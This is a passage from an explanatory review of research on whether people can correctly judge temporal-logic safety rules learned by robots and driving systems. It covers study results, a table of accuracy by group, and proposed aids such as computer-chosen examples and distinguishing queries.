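Most of the mistakes were dangerous because they involved accepting formulas that allowed the team to lose. Participants usually recognised valid formulas, but they were wrong more often than right about these invalid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. To check a safety rule, people need to look for a permitted plan that causes harm.

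Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity improved scores somewhat, but this group was as confident when wrong as when right.

Judging a single run seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers trained in temporal logic decided whether a trace satisfied a formula. These participants did better, although they again had more trouble with traces that did not satisfy the formula. But they had more training and only two possible answers, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

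In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game in which each person judged ten formulas and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. The other two also had to support each answer by drawing routes that obeyed the formula, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected routes that broke the formula.

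| Group | Accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing took nearly twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the formula they were meant to illustrate, which means many participants had misunderstood it.

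Drawing good routes did not guarantee a good judgement either. When a formula was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. Three successful examples may have reassured them that there were no bad routes. One participant used a more promising strategy, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught.

These studies are strong evidence that writing a rule as a logical formula does not by itself make it readable. They are weaker evidence about professional reviewers, because many participants were beginners, each took part in a single session, and the task was an abstract game. Both studies also come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

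The formulas also differed from learned driving rules. The motorway formula has no temporal operators, which should make it easier, but it contains 67 tests, not counting the "and"s and "or"s. The longest formula in the first study had 49 symbols in total.

Constraint-learning papers seldom test whether people can understand the learned rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable. Three cited research on people to support their approach, but none of the 25 tested the claim on human readers. Hurley and colleagues name six methods that also lack such tests, including *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which learned the rule about visiting A or B and then C. The papers on the motorway formula, the closed area and ILCL do not report tests with readers either.

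### Shorter rules and plain language

Neither study found that a formula's length or nesting significantly affected how accurately people judged it, so shortening rules may not make them easier to check. Siu and colleagues saw only a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex formulas. However, their shortest formula had 17 symbols, so a rule with two tests could still be easier to judge than one with 20. Shortening a rule can also remove a real constraint, as happened when the formula about A, B and C left out the obstacle.

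There is limited evidence that translating a rule into ordinary language helps people check it. Siu and colleagues showed participants some formulas as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but they were not significantly more accurate with it than with raw symbols. The main difficulty seems to be working out what a rule permits, and translating the symbols does not remove it.

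Tools that translate ordinary language into temporal logic, such as those in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, help people write rules. To review a learned rule, people need it translated from logic into ordinary language, but a fluent sentence can easily hide an error, as the bracket in ILCL shows.

Training might help more. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game in which players cast spells by making temporal formulas true. The game is meant as a 30-to-60-minute introduction, but the paper reports no measurements of how well players understand formulas afterwards. The spell cards do not yet use "until", the operator that causes the trouble in ILCL.

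### Examples chosen by a computer

People may do better if a computer chooses the examples. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, which a program can find by searching for low robustness. For the motorway formula, one example might be a car at 170 km/h with a gap of 19 metres, which most drivers would reject without reading any clauses. Such examples reveal rules that are too permissive. To reveal a rule that is too strict, the program would also have to show trajectories that only just break it, such as a car at 70 km/h in heavy traffic. Hurley and colleagues did not test the idea on people.

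A program can also explain a learned rule's verdict on an example. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. One is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict, and the other is a set that could reverse it if changed. For a robot that starts in green and then enters red, the first kind would be the single observation "in green at step 0". A reviewer could see from this that red had no effect on the verdict.

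Distinguishing queries go further by letting the reviewer label trajectories instead of reading a formula. If the candidates were the true and learned navigation rules, the reviewer could be shown a trajectory in which a robot starts in green and enters red.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* tested this on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all remaining candidates, it identified every target after an average of 6.2 answers beyond the first ten labelled traces. When it considered only trajectories possible in a particular environment, it needed an average of 2.5. Correct hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

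A simulated teacher that knew the target formula gave all the answers. Real people would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong label could eliminate the correct rule. The method also can't find a formula, such as one that always forbids red, unless someone includes it among the candidates.
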